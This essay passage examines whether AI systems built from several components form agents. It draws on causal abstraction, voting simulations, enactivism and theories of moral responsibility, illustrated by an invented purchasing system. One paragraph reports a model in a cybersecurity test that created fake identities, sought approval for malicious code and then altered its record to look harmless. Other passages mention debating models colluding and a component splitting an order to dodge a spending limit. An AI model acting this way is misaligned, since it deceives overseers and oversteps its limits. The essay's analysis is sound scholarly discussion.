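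This condition excludes less than its name suggests, because it rules out systems that never respond to their context but not systems that respond pointlessly. Suppose a script makes the payment program pay on the tenth of the month instead of the first whenever the bank changes its fees, for no reason. The program's behaviour differs between contexts, and a constant utility function still fits it, so it is a non-trivial agent relative to that function. Excluding systems like this would require a further condition, for example that the utility function must rule out some of the policies the system could have adopted.

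### From several components to one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction to decide whether several agents form a single agent. Causal abstraction makes precise the idea that a simple model can faithfully summarise a detailed one. A detailed model of the purchasing system might have a policy for each component. The simple model might have a single decision about how much to order, chosen to minimise the cost of keeping the warehouse stocked.

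A translation between the models specifies which detailed variables each simple variable stands for, how to convert their values, and how to convert interventions, which are deliberate changes to the mechanism variables. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if intervening in the detailed model and translating the result always gives the same outcome probabilities as translating the intervention and making it in the simple model. The probabilities must also match when nobody intervenes. An abstraction is strong if every setting of a mechanism in the simple model corresponds to some intervention in the detailed one.

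For the purchasing system, somebody could double the price of seals, run all six components and add up their orders, then double the price in the one-agent model and compare its order with that total. If the results agree for this and every other intervention that the translation covers, the one-agent model is a valid abstraction, and the components form a collective agent relative to that model's utility function. This test is much stricter than fitting the system's past orders, because many accounts of its goals can fit the same history.

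### The actor and the critic

One worked example is an actor-critic program from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The critic predicts the reward for each available action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The actor's utility is the predicted reward of the action it takes. The critic's utility is minus the square of its prediction error, which is highest when the predicted reward equals the actual reward.

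Suppose there are two actions, with true rewards of 1 and 3. An accurate critic predicts 1 and 3, so the actor takes the action worth 3. If somebody swaps the rewards, the critic's predictions swap too, and the actor changes its choice. Together, the actor and critic always take the action with the higher true reward, as a single agent that wanted reward would do.

Neither the actor nor the critic has reward as its goal. The critic scores as well by correctly predicting a reward of 1 as a reward of 3. The actor scores better when the critic predicts 100 than when it predicts 3, even if the true reward is 1. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a diagram with one agent also describes the pair correctly, and Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that the corresponding model is a strong abstraction. In that model, the actor's decision is a best response with the true reward as its utility.

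The result depends on the critic correctly predicting the value of actions the actor hasn't tried. Suppose it correctly predicts 1 for the first action but predicts 0 for the second, which is actually worth 3. The actor takes the first action and receives 1. The critic's error is zero, so it can't improve its score, and the actor has already chosen the action with the highest prediction. Each component is responding optimally to the other, but the pair is stuck on the worse action.

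The formal model excludes this case by setting the critic's predictions equal to the true expected rewards of both actions. (Rewards in the model are either 0 or 1, so the values 1 and 3 are only for illustration.) A real program could approach this accuracy by sometimes trying actions that look unpromising, but the proof concerns a critic that has finished learning. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not naturally cover learning itself, during which components may cycle instead of settling.

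The example shows the risk of checking components one at a time. Suppose the pump company's negotiator proposes whichever deal the checker scores highest, and the company trains the checker to predict the ratings that managers will later give. If the predictions are accurate, the system as a whole will pursue high ratings, though neither component has that goal. An auditor who looked only at each component's goal could miss that the system might favour deals that look better to managers than they are.

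### A limit on agency at higher levels

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that higher-level agency can't emerge under certain conditions. Take a strong abstraction and any mechanism variable in the simple model, such as the policy of a supposed collective agent. Suppose that two things are true:

- The translation is injective for the inputs to the corresponding decision, which means that different values of those inputs in the detailed model always remain different in the simple one.
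- The detailed mechanism variables that the policy stands for are independent, which means that each keeps the same setting in every context.

Then the policy in the simple model is not a non-trivial agent. Loosely, components that never change their policies can't add up to an agent that changes its own, provided the simple model keeps all the detail in what the components respond to.

The proviso about inputs is necessary because leaving out details of the inputs can make a fixed rule seem to change. Suppose a clerk always approves white forms and rejects yellow ones. If the simple model records only that a form arrived, the clerk will seem to become stricter whenever the share of yellow forms rises.

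The proposition doesn't apply to the actor-critic result, so that result is not a counterexample. The translation leaves out the critic, so the collective decision in the simple model represents only the actor's decision. The actor's policy is not independent, since it changes whenever the critic's predictions do. The actor was also already an agent in the detailed model, and the simple model only changes its goal from predicted reward to reward. The proposition therefore rules out one way of getting agency from components that don't adapt, but it doesn't rule out adaptive components jointly pursuing a goal that none of them has.

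### Countries of voters

Exact abstraction is probably impossible for most real groups, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a one-agent model can approximate a group. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each vote on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but suffer from the world total. The detailed model computes an equilibrium among all the citizens, while the simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's.

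The interventions reduced citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. A neural network learned from 1,000 of these interventions how to convert changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in their country's preferences. The simple model was then tested on whether it could predict pollution after 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicted the pollution level without any intervention (for the random dictator, the average level).

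The countries used one of three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the option with the greatest total benefit to its citizens. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for the country. The errors below are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, added up over the five countries.

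| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error with countries as agents | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is mainly a check that the method works. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the form that the simple model assumes, so an exact abstraction had to exist. According to Moen, the incentive to misreport preferences makes groups hard to predict as agents, and the VCG payments also remove that incentive. Median voting is more informative because a country run by its middle voter was not guaranteed to behave like one agent of this form, but it very nearly did.

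The random dictator result is harder to interpret. Once the lottery picks a dictator, the country does what one rational person wants, so it behaves very much like an agent. The simple model does badly because it has to predict the outcome without information about who the dictator is. A country with a single permanent dictator would be easy to predict.

Moen argues in *Redundant Group Agency* (2019) that a dictator's country is not an agent in its own right, because its attitudes are simply the dictator's. Successfully predicting a group's behaviour by treating it as an agent therefore can't show that the group is an agent distinct from whoever controls it. If the planner makes every important decision, the purchasing system may be perfectly predictable as an agent only because the planner is. Similarly, the supplier could predict the same orders by assuming that the pump company wants cheap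 seals, so accurate predictions don't show whether the supplier is dealing with one agent or two.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

If a system is an agent whenever the intentional stance is useful, a cleverer observer might find fewer agents. Dennett discusses an example, which he credits to Robert Nozick, of Martians who understand physics so well that they can predict every human movement from the particles involved. The Martians do not need to think of people as having beliefs, but it would be odd to conclude that, from the Martians' point of view, people have none.

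Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. In his example, Mrs Gardner tells her husband on the phone to pick up some wine, and her side of the call reveals that he will be home within the hour with his boss. A human who overhears this can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. The human has noticed a pattern that holds across many different physical routes. That pattern exists whether or not anybody looks for it, so an observer who chooses to take the intentional stance does not decide how well it works.

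This answers the Martians, but the causal version depends on the observer in a different way, because Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that which variables count as decisions or utilities depends on what else is in the model. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent in a model with mechanism variables but not in an essentially identical model without them. They propose measuring goal-directedness by predictive accuracy instead, which gives a continuous scale and needs only an ordinary causal model.

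The problem is acute for language models. Suppose the planner's internal settings stay fixed, but it orders less after reading that prices have risen. If the causal model treats the price notice as one of the planner's inputs, the planner is following a single fixed rule from notices to orders and has not adapted. If the model leaves the notice out, the planner's policy changes when prices do, so it can qualify as a non-trivial agent. The planner is the same in both descriptions. Anyone using the limit on emergent agency to certify that a system is safe would therefore first have to justify the choice of variables.

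### Shared goals and separate ones

Black-box tests use only behaviour, so they may fail to distinguish a common goal from separate goals that happen to produce the same behaviour. Suppose the market researcher favours nearby suppliers and the negotiator favours cheap ones, and for a year the nearest supplier has also been the cheapest. The orders suggest that the system seeks only low prices. Raising the nearest supplier's price above a competitor's could expose the coincidence, because the two components would then favour different suppliers. The causal account, which considers such interventions, is much better in this respect than one that uses only past behaviour.

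A system can happen to act like a single agent under every intervention that the one-agent model covers. The actor and the critic act as if they jointly wanted reward, even when the actions, their effects or the rewards are changed, and on the predictive view this is enough to make reward their collective goal. But the model does not cover changes to the critic. If a hacker makes the critic predict 5 for the action worth 1, the actor will take it, and the model will wrongly predict that the pair takes the action worth 3. Anyone deciding whether to trust such a system would want to know about this weakness, and looking inside the system could reveal it.

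Sharing a goal is not enough for collective agency either. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents with the same utility function that each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If both choose 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so each choice is a best response to the other. A single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for both and get 2. The pair is therefore not a collective agent under best-response rationality, although it would be if each agent chose on the correct assumption that the other would respond to its choice.

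The method of Kenton and colleagues makes the opposite error. In a game where a robot helps a human and both have the same utility function, the method wrongly assigns all the decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues present this as a flaw to fix, since their method assumes that different agents have different utility functions.

The distinction has practical consequences for debate, a proposed safety method in which AI models argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that debate could fail if the debaters formed a collective agent with some other aim. Engineers who found a misleading debate would need to know whether the debaters were coordinating or had separately learned to say what the judge likes to hear. Cutting off communication between the debaters might stop them coordinating, but it would not change what each had learned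 separately.

### When a collection becomes a higher-level agent

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thinks the field lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made of other agents. In a dialogue with the AI model Claude in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), he asks what makes something a real "superagent" and not just several agents in the same place. He has no satisfactory answer. His working test, taken from Dennett, is whether it is useful to take the intentional stance towards both the whole and its parts.

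Kulveit wants a theory that describes agents at every level as the same kind of object. A theory in which agents vote to produce a contract would not qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also represent goals and beliefs, and cover conflicts between levels, such as when a whole gains agency at its parts' expense or when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.

Causal games meet the first of these requirements, since the same definition of an agent applies to citizens and countries. They represent goals as utility functions, but best-response rationality doesn't require explicit beliefs. They handle conflicts between levels less well. An abstraction replaces the detailed model with a simpler one, so the country and its citizens appear as agents in separate models, which makes it hard to represent the country as having a goal about its citizens.

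A reader reviewing Kulveit's dialogue suggests a toy model that is stricter about predictions that are too easy to make. In this model, a group's decision shows collective intent only if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the uniquely best option. A constant utility function never meets this condition because it makes all options equally good. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. If both toss coins, the four possible combinations are equally likely. No utility function makes this uniquely best for the pair, because its expected utility is the average of the four combinations' utilities, and an average can't be higher than all the numbers in it. Each player can still have a reason to toss a coin if she thinks the other's choice depends on hers, as in a game where a predictable player loses. Both players can therefore act intentionally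 without their joint decision showing collective intent.

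## The view that agency comes in degrees and depends on the purpose

A third group of writers doubts that there is a single answer to whether a system is an agent. They hold that a system can have more or less agency, and that how much it needs depends on what people want to do with it. Similarly, a marathon runner and a weightlifter are both fit, but it makes little sense to ask which is fitter without naming a task, such as carrying a piano upstairs.

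Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break agency into seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, pursuing goals, estimating the value of possible actions, choosing between them, planning and monitoring actions, learning from unexpected results, and doing all this without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, so they describe an agent by how much it has of each rather than by a single ranking. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a coral reef to settle. A grain of sand might drift along the same path, but nothing inside it directs it there.

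List's three conditions set a minimum for being an agent, while Chai and Railton are more interested in how agents differ above that minimum. They also accept that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent, so having six components doesn't disqualify the purchasing system.

### What the supplier sees and what the engineer sees

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) proposes three criteria for agency. An agent is interactive if it changes state in response to its surroundings, autonomous if it can change state without outside prompting, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. For the purchasing system, the state might include the list of parts to buy, and one rule might be to reorder seals when fewer than 500 are left.

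Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer has chosen to describe. The supplier's description covers only emails and payments. At this level the system is interactive, because it answers quotations. It seems autonomous, because on Monday morning it asks about seals although nobody has written to it. It also seems to have changed its own rules, because after two late deliveries it starts to demand a penalty clause in every contract.

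The engineer's description includes the sales forecasts, the planner's instructions, the shared memory and the fixed numerical settings of the language models. In this description, the Monday email is a response to a forecast that arrived on Sunday night, and the same settings and instructions produce the penalty clause once the memory contains two late deliveries. At this level of detail, the system is still interactive but fails the other two criteria.

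Both descriptions are accurate. The supplier uses one to decide how to bargain, and the engineer uses the other to find faults. This becomes a problem when one party has reasons to use both. After the valve order, the pump company might tell the supplier that the system acted on its own, and tell its investors that the system only ever follows instructions. Each statement is true at one level of description. A court couldn't use the criteria to choose between the levels, because it would have to choose one before it could apply them.

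Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, argue that something is visible at the designer's level that is hidden at the user's. They imagine a table that controls what an artificial agent does. If the agent can't modify the table, it is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. Even if the agent can rewrite the whole table, the designer keeps strong moral responsibility. The argument is persuasive when one team has chosen to build a machine that rewrites itself. It is harder to apply if the pump company bought its planner and negotiator from different developers and hired a contractor to connect them, since nobody designed the whole table.

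Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility. They describe morality as a threshold on what an observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold rules out orders to factories with locked fire exits, one such order would make the purchasing system an evil agent, even though it might have no mind and deserve no blame. This sense of "moral agent" is much weaker than List's. It could help a regulator decide which systems to switch off, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to resent a system.

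### A profile of the system and of one component

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on four scales. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much the agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. The same degree of control therefore counts for more in a warehouse than in a simulation. Goal complexity depends on whether the agent can break a goal into parts and balance them against each other. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

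The first two rows below are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scores for a program that plays the board game Go and for a driverless taxi. The other two apply their scales to the invented purchasing system.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo vehicle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Purchasing system | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Its negotiator | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

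The purchasing system scores 4 for autonomy because it handles ordinary orders alone and staff step in only when something unusual happens. It scores 3 for efficacy because it can spend a lot of money but relies on people to move the goods. It must balance stock, price and legal rules, and its work covers finance, law and logistics. The negotiator pursues one goal, a good price, by writing emails. The language model inside the negotiator could do far more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have very different profiles in different settings.

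The negotiator has less autonomy than the purchasing system because the planner tells it what to buy and the checker can reject the result. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow that outside control can come from another AI system. The planner and checker are outside the negotiator but inside the purchasing system, so their control reduces only the negotiator's autonomy. Anyone who draws up a profile must therefore first decide which components the agent includes.

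The scores also involve judgement. Somebody could give the purchasing system 2 for generality because all its work is purchasing, just as all of a Waymo vehicle's work is driving. Adding the scores up would be a mistake, because the purchasing system and the Waymo vehicle both total 14 even though only the vehicle can hit a person.

Profiles are more useful when each scale guides a different decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that autonomy should determine how closely people monitor an agent, and that efficacy should determine how strict its safety requirements are. Complex goals make it harder to check that the agent is doing what people want. Generality affects whether a regulator can rely on rules written for one industry.

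Researchers with other purposes choose other scales. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence to measure agency. Chai and Railton associate fixed responses with less flexibility, and observe that humans and other natural agents revise even their final goals. A system that never reconsiders its goals could therefore score high on the first account and low on the second. The disagreement makes sense because a regulator worried about losing control has reason to fear a system whose goals are hard to change, while Chai and Railton want to explain how agency helps living things and machines solve problems.

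### Measuring agency by what information is worth

Some researchers want a measure that relies less on a rater's judgement. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed one in 2018, based on how far a system's information about its surroundings helps it to go on existing. They start with the system's viability, which is roughly how well it keeps its ordered state instead of decaying. They then compare what happens with and without the information:

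value of information = viability with the information intact − viability with it scrambled

On this account, an autonomous agent is a physical system with a large amount of information that matters to its survival. Scrambling breaks the match between a system and its surroundings, and the effect on survival shows how much the information mattered. Two rocks swapped between hillsides last about as long as before, but an animal moved to a strange territory may starve because it no longer knows where to find food. The value of information can also be negative, since mistaken information can do harm.

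An engineer could run a similar test on the purchasing system by replacing its shared memory with a bicycle maker's and counting how many more bad orders it places. The false entry about the valve shortage would have negative value, because the system would have ordered better without it. Repeating the test for other kinds of work would give the system a separate grade in each domain, without anyone having to decide whether it is conscious.

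Lawyers who used such grades would also need to explain where a system's abilities come from, which is partly how its components are arranged. Suppose the company moves the checker so that it reads each order after the payment component has sent the money. Every component can still do what it could do before, but the system can no longer stop a bad order. The arrangement can therefore give a system abilities that its components lack, without adding anything mysterious.

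The measure is much less clear as a legal test. The purchasing system continues to exist as long as the pump company pays for the computers, which may have little to do with what is in its memory. The bicycle experiment avoids this problem by measuring good orders instead of survival, but the experimenter then chooses the goal, and the original measure was attractive because nobody had to choose one. The formula also provides no threshold for how much useful information a system needs before it can sign a contract.

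### What delegating, trusting, promising and blaming require

The graded view is most plausible for everyday dealings, because different dealings require different abilities of the other party. To delegate a task, a manager needs someone who can do it, keep within limits and recognise when to come back and ask, but who need not have a conscience. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn. In a system with several components, however, the limits must apply to every component that might break them. If a manager tells the planner to ask before spending more than £5,000 and the negotiator splits an £8,000 purchase into two orders of £4,000, the system has broken its limits, even though the planner understood them.

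Trust depends on a track record, which a party can build only if it stays the same. Chai and Railton expect reputation to matter more as AI agents trade and form alliances, but they warn that the agent behind an outcome can be hard to identify when a system runs several agents at once and its developers keep updating or replacing them. For example, a supplier that has dealt happily with the purchasing system for a year may not know that the system's planner was replaced last night.

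A system can also use several names at once. Fourie describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute about Mythos 5, a then-unreleased Anthropic model. During a cybersecurity test, the model created several fake identities and tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

People's willingness to trust a system is weak evidence that it deserves trust. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite research from the 1990s by Clifford Nass and colleagues, who found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know the computers are not human. Chai and Railton cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which using AI made people less confident in their own beliefs. The participants deferred to the AI even when they had evidence against its advice.

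Promising requires more. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker who means something intends a certain response from the listener and intends the listener to recognise that intention. A promise plausibly requires this too, since the supplier has to recognise that the buyer intends the supplier to rely on being paid. The party making the promise must also understand that the promise applies to itself. Ward imagines an AI system that knows certain systems should send users regular updates, but sends none because it does not know that it is one of them.

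The purchasing system could fail in much the same way. Suppose the negotiator promises payment within ten days, but the payment component pays every bill after thirty. The negotiator can represent what the supplier expects but can't send money, and the component that sends it has no record of the promise. A simple remedy is for the negotiator to record the date in the shared memory and for the payment component to read it. In companies, salespeople already make promises that the accounts department keeps. A system can therefore make promises through many components, as long as something reliably carries the commitment from one to another.

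Blame is the most demanding of the four. Besides the conditions for moral responsibility that List sets out, it usually involves expecting the other party to understand the complaint and change. Chai and Railton think penalties could work on AI agents, since losing resources or freedom of action would set back the agents' goals, and the agents could learn from the loss. They point out that people already hold companies accountable without assuming that companies have unified minds or moral emotions.

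The comparison with a company is limited, because a fine changes a company partly through people who dislike losing money or their jobs. If the valve supplier complains, the negotiating component may write an apology while the market research component keeps recording factory closures as shortages. Blame has an effect only if the complaint reaches the component that made the mistake or an engineer who can fix it. If the company replaces the faulty component before the penalty is imposed, the penalty falls on a system that may no longer have the fault.

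Some responses to bad behaviour require less of a system than blame does. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) distinguishes behaviour that departs from expectations, behaviour that breaks a legal rule and behaviour that is criminal. Two purchasing systems that jointly distort prices without clearly breaking the law would belong in the first group. Suppliers could refuse to deal with them, and would only need to be able to recognise the systems to do so. Convicting a system of fraud would require more, because fraud normally involves an intention to deceive.

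### Whether courts can work with degrees

A judge can't rule that the pump company's system is 60% a party to the contract. The supplier either has a valid claim against somebody or doesn't, and a profile with four scores does not settle which. This is a serious objection to replacing the question "is it an agent?" with a set of measurements.

Those who think agency comes in degrees can reply that the law already deals with graded capacities. A child's maturity comes in degrees, and age limits like those in the Finnish law on religious membership turn it into a series of yes-or-no questions. A court could do the same for a purchasing system by asking whether it was competent to make this kind of contract at this price.

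Age thresholds for children work partly because children mature at roughly similar rates and everyone has a date of birth. AI systems have nothing comparable to age. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that new tools or a better memory can change an agent's profile, and they leave open when a changed agent counts as a different one. Any legal threshold would therefore have to rest on tests of a particular version in a particular job, with new tests after major changes. Companies would also have an incentive to game the threshold. If high autonomy brought extra duties, the pump company could make its system look less autonomous by having an employee click "approve" on every order without reading it.

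Some institutions, however, do not need a threshold. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes insurance that prices risk according to a system's agency, as well as limits on agency in particular domains. An insurer can charge slightly more for a slightly more independent system without deciding whether it is an agent. Courts also sometimes divide damages in proportion to fault, but they first need another rule to decide who can be liable.

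### Who answers when a system's abilities are uneven

Suppose the purchasing system negotiates very well but has only a crude checklist for import law. It gets an excellent price on valves that contain an illegal amount of lead. The system is highly agentic in bargaining and barely agentic in legal compliance, but both tasks were part of the same order. If responsibility simply followed the degree of agency, the system would be responsible for the order's price, while someone else would be responsible for the lead.

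The grades help show what the pump company should have done, because the weaker a system is in a domain, the stronger the case for human supervision there. A company that knows its system is weak on import law should have a person check imports, just as parents may let a teenager buy her own lunch but not sign a lease. But the grades don't determine whether the pump company, the developer of the checker or the contractor who connected the components should pay if nobody checks, so somebody has to decide that separately.

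Besides uneven abilities, mistakes that arise between components pose a difficulty. In the original valve order, each component did its own job, and the mistake arose somewhere between research and planning. The system could have received high grades for finance, law and logistics, and none of those grades would have shown which person should have prevented the mistake.

It would be worse still if people took a high grade as a reason to excuse companies. The pump company could then reduce its responsibility by giving the system more independence, which is the opposite of what a supplier or a regulator would want. Grodzinsky and colleagues avoid this by keeping designers strongly responsible even for systems that can rewrite their own rules. Treating the system as a legal agent need not excuse the company either. Fourie notes that employees remain legal agents in their own right while acting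 for an employer. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the driver and the employer can both be liable, and the driver's skill does not reduce what the employer owes.

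## The view that no such system is an agent, however it is organised

Several philosophers think that a system built from AI components has no agency to grade, however the components are arranged, because agency requires something that organisation doesn't supply. Enactivists think such a system lacks a life to sustain, and Manuel Velasquez thinks it lacks a conscious mind. Other writers focus on blame and rights, which they think require the right kind of history, purposes of one's own or a lasting subject of experience.

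### The bacterium and the language model

Enactivism is the view that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves going. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009 that something is an agent if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Individuality: it produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so sets its own boundary, instead of having an observer draw one round it.
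- Normativity: some things are good or bad for it because of what it needs to keep going.
- Interactional asymmetry: it actively regulates its exchange with its surroundings according to those needs, which makes it the source of what it does.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its internal chemical machinery and the membrane that separates it from the water. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what that machinery needs, whatever an observer thinks. The bacterium also does the swimming itself, whereas a hospital patient whom a nurse washes and feeds gets what she needs through the nurse's actions.

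*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies these conditions to large language models and concludes that the models are not agents. People and companies build a model and keep it running. It is even hard to say whether the supposed agent is the text being processed, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. Nothing the model writes puts its existence at risk, and engineers chose the measure of error that training reduces. The model also produces text only when prompted, though it partly meets the last condition because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

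This account has an advantage over Dennett's and over Floridi and Sanders's, which have trouble when observers describe the same thing differently. A bacterium has a membrane and can starve however observers describe it. The account also easily excludes the lectern and the sprinkler.

### Whether memory, tools and more models would help

Barandiaran and Almendros consider five things that engineers add to a language model to make it more like an agent: memory, planning, evaluation of its own output, tools, and other models to work with. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and runs his life from notes and photographs. The additions bring a system closer to the asymmetry condition, because it can rewrite the material it will respond to next. But they don't make it produce itself or give it needs, so Barandiaran and Almendros still don't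 consider it an agent.

The purchasing system fits this diagnosis well. It chooses which suppliers to approach and changes its terms when they deliver late, so it does a good deal to regulate its dealings with the world. But it relies on others to keep it running, since the pump company pays for the computers, and engineers replace the planner. Running short of seals or buying four thousand useless valves harms the company but not the system itself.

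Some of the evidence for this view is out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros write that a language model never realises its mistake unless somebody prompts it, but they also describe newer "reasoning" models with built-in self-evaluation. Self-evaluation doesn't refute their main point, since a component that catches errors may still be applying a standard that somebody else set.

A different arrangement would test the argument harder. Suppose the company pays the purchasing system a share of whatever it saves, and the system has to rent its own computers and buy a replacement whenever a component fails. If its balance reaches zero, it shuts down, so bad purchases threaten its existence. An enactivist could object that the company invented this danger and that other firms make all the parts, whereas a bacterium makes its own. That difference matters if individuality has to be chemical. But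 Barandiaran and Almendros think individuality can also arise in mental life, where a person's identity is a network of habits that she maintains by acting on them. If habits are enough for people, it isn't obvious why a self-sustaining pattern of purchasing could never be enough. The enactivist argument is therefore strong against present systems but weaker as a case against every way they could be organised.

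The best reply accepts that today's systems fail the conditions but denies that all agents have to meet them. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves say that if thinking consists of representing the world and drawing inferences, it is difficult to rule out language models as agents. Their negative conclusion is about autonomous agency in the enactivist sense. They call what a machine does an "operation" and what an agent does an "action", and use "task" for a process that can be described as either. The valve supplier wants somebody to perform the task of paying, so it has little reason to care whether the buyer could starve, but good reason to care who will pay if the buyer doesn't.

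### Acts that begin in a mind

Velasquez's objection doesn't depend on biology. In Fourie's summary, Velasquez argued in 1983 that actions originate in a corporation's members, never in the corporation itself, which carries out their intentions while also helping to shape them. In 2003 he argued that a corporation lacks intrinsic intentionality, which a person has because her beliefs and purposes literally reside in her conscious mind. A group has only "as-if" intentionality. This can be a description by analogy, as when a journalist writes that a company is nervous, or a decision to deal with the group as if it had real intentions, which is common in law.

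Velasquez explains the case of the employees who voted, premise by premise, for a sacrifice that none of them supported, without attributing a mind to the group. Each vote came from an individual's mind, and the employees' rule for combining votes produced the result. Similarly, a traffic jam can form without any driver intending it, and nobody explains the jam by attributing an intention to the traffic. H. D. Lewis gave a moral reason to stop at individuals. In 1948, when people were debating the guilt of the German nation, he argued that respect for the dignity of individuals requires us to accept that only they act and answer for their actions.

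A company's act can be traced back to human members who have intentions, but the valve order traces back to AI components (a market researcher, a planner and a negotiator) that have no intrinsic intentionality unless they are conscious. The employees who set up the system and the developers who trained the models did not intend to buy valves either. If the components are not conscious, then on Velasquez's view nobody bought the valves intentionally, and the order was more like a fire that spreads from a badly kept stove. If they are conscious, the order originated in one or more of them. In either case, the system as a whole is not an agent.

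So Velasquez's conclusion still stands, but it loses one of the arguments for it. He can say that corporate agency is unnecessary because a company already contains real agents, whose actions explain what it does. The purchasing system may contain no real agents, so his conclusion there depends entirely on the claim that intentions need a conscious mind.

Barandiaran and Almendros trace the appearance of intention to derived intentionality, the kind that signs and artefacts have. Training texts have meaning because people meant something by them. A model derives its purposeful-looking structure from those texts, and its own output then shapes what it writes next. This helps explain how the negotiator's email can be about valves, but it doesn't identify anyone who intended to buy them.

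List would reply that the explanation "it expected a shortage" works whether or not the expectation is conscious, and that we believe in agents of any kind because we need them to explain behaviour. Velasquez can accept the explanation and still call it an as-if one. The two would then agree about everything the system will do but disagree about whether a real intention requires something more. That further requirement matters most for blame, since it is hard to resent something that has no mind, and much less for contracts. Velasquez himself recognises as-if intentions that people adopt by decision. A legislature could use that category to treat the purchasing system as a party to a contract, so his argument is a poor objection to legal agency.

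### Responsibility and where values come from

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that neither robots nor collective agents are morally responsible. Unlike the enactivists, they are willing to suppose that a robot has every capacity moral agency requires, but they think its history would still disqualify it.

Their argument relies on the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy. In one of Mele's examples, Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has come to value her work above almost everything. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed, and she wakes up with the same values as Ann and cannot give them up. The two women now reason and choose alike, but Beth's devotion to work doesn't seem to be her own, because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to assess and control what she values.

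The argument can be reconstructed with three premises. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous with respect to the values it acts on. It is not autonomous in this sense if somebody else installed those values in a way that bypassed its control and left it unable to shed them. Designers install a robot's values in this way. So a robot is not responsible for acting on its values, however well it reasons.

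If this is right, List's conditions for responsibility are incomplete. They concern moral agency, information and control at the time of the choice, and Beth could meet them all on the morning after the brainwashing. List's comparison between developers and parents is a partial answer, since parents also shape values their children never asked for. Hakli and Mäkelä could respond that a child gradually learns to question what her parents taught her, while a developer can test a model and retrain it until it has the values the developer wants.

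A better reply is that the problem in Beth's case was that brainwashing overrode values she already had, whereas a model has no values before its training to override. If coming from outside were enough to disqualify a value, most of the values people learn in childhood would be disqualified too.

The history of a system with several components can count for or against treating its policies as its own. Suppose the purchasing system has stopped buying from factories with locked fire exits, after recording years of inspection reports and campaigners' letters. One night an engineer replaces the planner's instructions, and the next morning the system buys from the cheapest factory regardless. This seems very similar to what happened to Beth, and it would be odd to blame the system instead of the engineer. The earlier policy is more plausibly the system's own. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument therefore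 supports adding a condition about history to List's three, but it doesn't rule out that some artificial system could meet that condition.

### Skill without purposes of its own

Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, makes a related distinction between mechanistic agency, which is the ability to take in information and act on it in pursuit of goals, and volitional agency, which is the ability to choose in light of the kind of agent one wants to become. Dai takes the second idea from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who calls it strong evaluation. For example, a woman who returns a lost wallet because she wants to be an honest person is a strong evaluator, whereas if she returns it in the hope of a reward, she is weighing outcomes.

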